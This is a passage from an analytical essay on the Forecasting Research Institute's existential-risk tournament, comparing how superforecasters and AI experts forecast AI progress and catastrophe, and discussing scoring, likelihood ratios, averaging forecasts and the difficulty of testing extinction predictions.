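|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means that more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. The medians come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

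The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement is probably about how fragile the world is in general.

Readers who commented on that announcement raised some problems with the numbers. About 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been more interested than most in unusual risks. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when they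 answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the answer format probably swayed tournament participants less, since most of the experts had already thought about the subject. That seems likely, but nobody had tested the effect of the format on the participants.

### Paying people to predict each other

The institute could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for questions that ran past 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts.

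The people who best predicted others' forecasts were less worried about AI. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). If people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting the world, this favors the skeptics. Hadshar notes some evidence of such a link for short-range questions, but little for long-range ones. The superforecasters also led because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts together, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well.

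Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. People can misjudge their colleagues' views and still be right about AI. Reciprocal scoring only measures opinions against other opinions, so the institute had to wait for questions about the world to resolve before it could check forecasts against events.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute published its analysis that September and summarized it in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

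Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

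However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules' success is therefore limited evidence about how to forecast catastrophe. A rule that always predicts no change would give AI extinction a probability of zero, and its excellent record before any extinction wouldn't show that zero was correct.

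The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on short-run questions correlated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant, so neither skeptics nor concerned people can claim that the best forecasters in the tournament agreed with them. A modest correlation may still exist, because 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill and many of them hardly distinguished one participant from another.

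These scores also had trouble separating the worried from the unworried because two people who give an event the same probability get the same score for it. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement quotes the tournament report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when no embarrassing result is due for decades. That may be true, but people who sincerely expected AI to become dangerous only later would produce the same pattern.

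### Four surprises about AI

The superforecasters and the experts did disagree about AI progress, and the experts were more accurate. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). The fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and systems reached that level in July 2025. The last column shows the experts' probability for the actual outcome divided by the superforecasters'.

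| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Neither group did well. On the olympiad question, the experts' squared error was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, while a forecast of 50 percent would have given an error of 0.25.

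The last column gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which an observer should multiply her odds that the experts, rather than the other group, are the better guide to AI progress. If she first thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide, the olympiad result should raise her confidence in the experts from 50 percent to about 79 percent. The log score contains the same information, since the experts' score was better by 1.32 nats, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio of 3.7.

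The combined ratio for the four results is probably between 3.7 and 65, and nearer the lower figure. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be correct if the results were independent. They plainly weren't, because general progress in language models lay behind all of them. The lower figure assumes that any future with an olympiad gold by 2025 was bound to include the three benchmark scores too. Each group's probability for all four results would then equal its probability for the gold medal, and the combined ratio would be the gold medal's ratio of 3.7.

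On the green technology questions, unlike the AI ones, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture than there was, and the experts were again further off. These were mostly different experts, so their mistakes don't count against the AI specialists. But the results are relevant to a belief that many skeptics in the 2023 study relied on, that the world usually changes slowly. In the tournament, the people who expected less change were more accurate about hydrogen but less accurate about AI.

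### From progress to catastrophe

The factor of 3.7 wouldn't change an estimate of catastrophic risk much, even if the concerned camp could apply it there. An observer who gives equal weight to the experts' 3 percent for AI extinction and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would estimate 1.7 percent. If she instead gives the experts 3.7 times as much weight as the superforecasters, her estimate rises to 2.4 percent.

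She probably shouldn't shift them that far, because the superforecasters could have been wrong about the speed of AI and right about its dangers. After the tournament, participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can replace human labor across the board) had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 percent among the experts. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times as high with it, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do.

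Faster progress can still be a reason to worry more. A superforecaster who accepted these conditional figures and became convinced that such AI would arrive by 2070 should more than quadruple his estimate, but he has no reason to adopt the experts' estimate on this evidence alone.

The experts also do not all belong to the concerned camp. Their median estimate for extinction was 3 percent, well below the 10 percent that the institute looked for when it recruited concerned participants in 2023. Two of the skeptics in that 2023 study were specialists. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more.

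Some superforecasters were worried, too. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes one of the more concerned, Peter McCluskey, in a 2023 review of the tournament for Astral Codex Ten. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. This is one man's impression, and he saw only a small part of the tournament. Still, a good result for "experts" on a benchmark question is quite indirect evidence for a safety researcher's estimate of 20 percent.

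### What the newer panel has found

Since 2025 the institute has also regularly surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which will add many more forecasts that can be scored.

The panel's first scored results look like the tournament's. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, and that the new model solved five while earlier models had together solved three. So the jump was smaller than it sounds,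 though it still equaled about four years of progress on the median expert's forecast.

By spring 2026 the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence existed under a demanding definition. Both groups gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it would, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

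The superforecasters moved further than the experts to reach similar views. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. One would hope to see this change in people who had underestimated AI and noticed. Because the two groups now give nearly the same forecasts, future questions about progress will do less to separate them.

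The panel's estimates of catastrophic risk depend strongly on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress to 2030 was slow and 10 percent if it was rapid. So for these experts, evidence of fast progress does raise the estimated risk, by up to a factor of about five.

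One of the tournament's remaining questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. A yes would therefore favor the experts by a factor of 9, a larger likelihood ratio than the olympiad produced, while a no would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

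### Why averaging helps when both camps expect it to hurt

The largest gain in accuracy in the tournament came from combining people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, enough to move from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The gap between the best and worst groups was less than a fifth of that, at 0.18 standard deviations. The medians may also have been slightly more accurate than assuming nothing would change, though not more accurate than assuming the existing trend would continue.

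The tournament's results are awkward for anyone who expects their own probabilities to be the most accurate. On each question, a coherent participant who knew the median forecast expected it to be less accurate than her own. Most participants were wrong about this over the whole set of questions.

Part of the explanation is convexity, the condition in Joyce's list under which an even compromise beats two people's average score. For squared error, a little algebra gives the size of the gain. Let a and b be their credences, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average of their squared errors, minus the squared error of their average credence, is

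½(a−x)² + ½(b−x)² − (½(a+b)−x)² = ¼(a−b)².

The gain does not depend on the outcome x. For the two camps' closing medians, which average 10.06 percent, the gain is 0.0099.

Yet each camp expects the average to do worse than its own number, also by 0.0099. The amount is the same because the average is half the gap away from each camp's number, and the square of half the gap is ¼(a−b)². The two results are consistent because they compare the average with different things. A concerned person expects a coin toss between the camps to do about 0.02 worse than her own 20 percent, and the average to do only half as much worse. She agrees that the average beats the coin toss, but that gives her no reason to give up her own figure.

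The average also can't beat both camps on this question. The outcome is either 0 or 1, and both credences lie on the same side of it, so whichever camp turns out closer will also beat the average. The hydrogen forecasts also missed on the same side, since both medians were too low. An average of $4.00 would have done worse than the superforecasters' $4.50, though its squared error would have been smaller than the mean of the two groups' squared errors. With quantities like this, averaging works best when people miss in different directions and their errors cancel.

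An outsider whose own credence is between about 5.1 and 15 percent should use the average of the two camps' figures, because she expects it to have a lower squared error than either one. Someone with no settled view also has reason to use it, because the tournament gave her no good grounds for trusting one group over the other in general.

Suppose a member of one camp had answered all 38 questions, expected to beat the median each time, and usually lost to it. She would have good evidence that the median, whatever it turns out to be, is a better guide than her own judgment on questions like those, much as Alice had reason to adopt whatever Bob told her. She would then have to decide whether AI catastrophe is a question like those, and whose median to use. If she pooled everyone who answered the AI extinction question, the 88 superforecasters would outnumber the 29 experts, and the median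 would be close to the superforecasters' own.

Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, far above both groups in the tournament. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the results had lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25 percent, and that he might have lowered it further if McCluskey's account hadn't made the other participants' arguments sound so weak. He limited his update because of his own judgment of those arguments, but the tournament's results were supposed to check that judgment.

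### A question that resolves once

Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, made forecasts testable by asking people for precise predictions and then waiting for a deadline. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) notes that waiting is not a fully satisfactory way to test a prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it. The 2023 definition of existential catastrophe also included a collapse lasting at least a million years, which would take that long to confirm.

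Years without a catastrophe are evidence for the skeptics' figure, but this evidence builds up slowly, and even reaching 2100 would favor their figure by a factor of only 1.25. Suppose each camp's closing median in 2023 came from a constant yearly risk, h, over the 77 years from 2024 through 2100. The chance of getting through all of them is then (1−h)⁷⁷. For the concerned camp this has to equal 0.8, so h is about 0.29 percent, or 1 in 346. For the skeptics it has to equal 0.9988, so h is about 0.0016 percent, or 1 in 64,000.

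The yearly risks differ by a factor of about 186, but both camps expect almost every individual year to pass safely. The last column is for an observer who initially considers the two figures equally likely.

| No catastrophe through | Chance of this, concerned | Chance of this, skeptics | Factor favoring skeptics | Observer's confidence in skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 98.0% | 99.99% | 1.02 | 50.5% |
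| 2050 | 92.5% | 99.96% | 1.08 | 51.9% |
| 2075 | 86.0% | 99.92% | 1.16 | 53.7% |
| 2100 | 80.0% | 99.88% | 1.25 | 55.5% |

By 2050, the observer would have learned less from 27 quiet years than she learned about AI progress from one mathematics competition. The concerned person's estimate for the period up to 2100 would have fallen to about 13.5 percent, but only because part of the dangerous period was over, so she could still think her 2023 estimate had been right.

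The risk probably isn't constant, and many concerned people expect most of it within a few decades, but this makes the evidence accumulate only a little faster. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. If the decade passed without that happening, the factor between a forecast of exactly 10 percent and one near zero would be 1.11.

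Having only one such question is a bigger problem than the low probabilities. If the concerned camp gave 20 percent and the skeptics 0.12 percent on each of 14 independent questions, and every answer turned out to be no, the record would favor the skeptics by about 22 to 1. If exactly one answer were yes, it would favor the concerned camp by about 9 to 1. Insurers can learn about rare fires this way because they cover many houses.

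Smaller disasters could supply the missing questions. Harford describes a new project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, which may be informative about the larger ones. But the smaller losses can help decide between two groups only if the groups disagree about them. In the 2026 panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert said 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70. If this happens, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.13, even though they were less worried than the experts about extinction in 2022.

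AI forecasters belong to neither camp, so their estimates could help settle the dispute, but they earned their reputation on ordinary questions with near deadlines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that one of them won a seasonal forecasting cup that September, and that the institute had found AI systems level with superforecasters in July. The systems in Tetlock's project put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats it as an open problem how far success on ordinary questions carries over to stranger ones, and mentions a test about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts.

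Human forecasters have the same gap in their record. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a literature review which concluded that nobody knows whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that governments shouldn't rely on these numbers, because no validated model or method produced them. The tournament supports the premise, since forecasters' accuracy scores had no detectable relation to their estimates of extinction. The conclusion is harder to accept in full, because a government that ignores the numbers still has to decide how much to spend on precautions, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very small.
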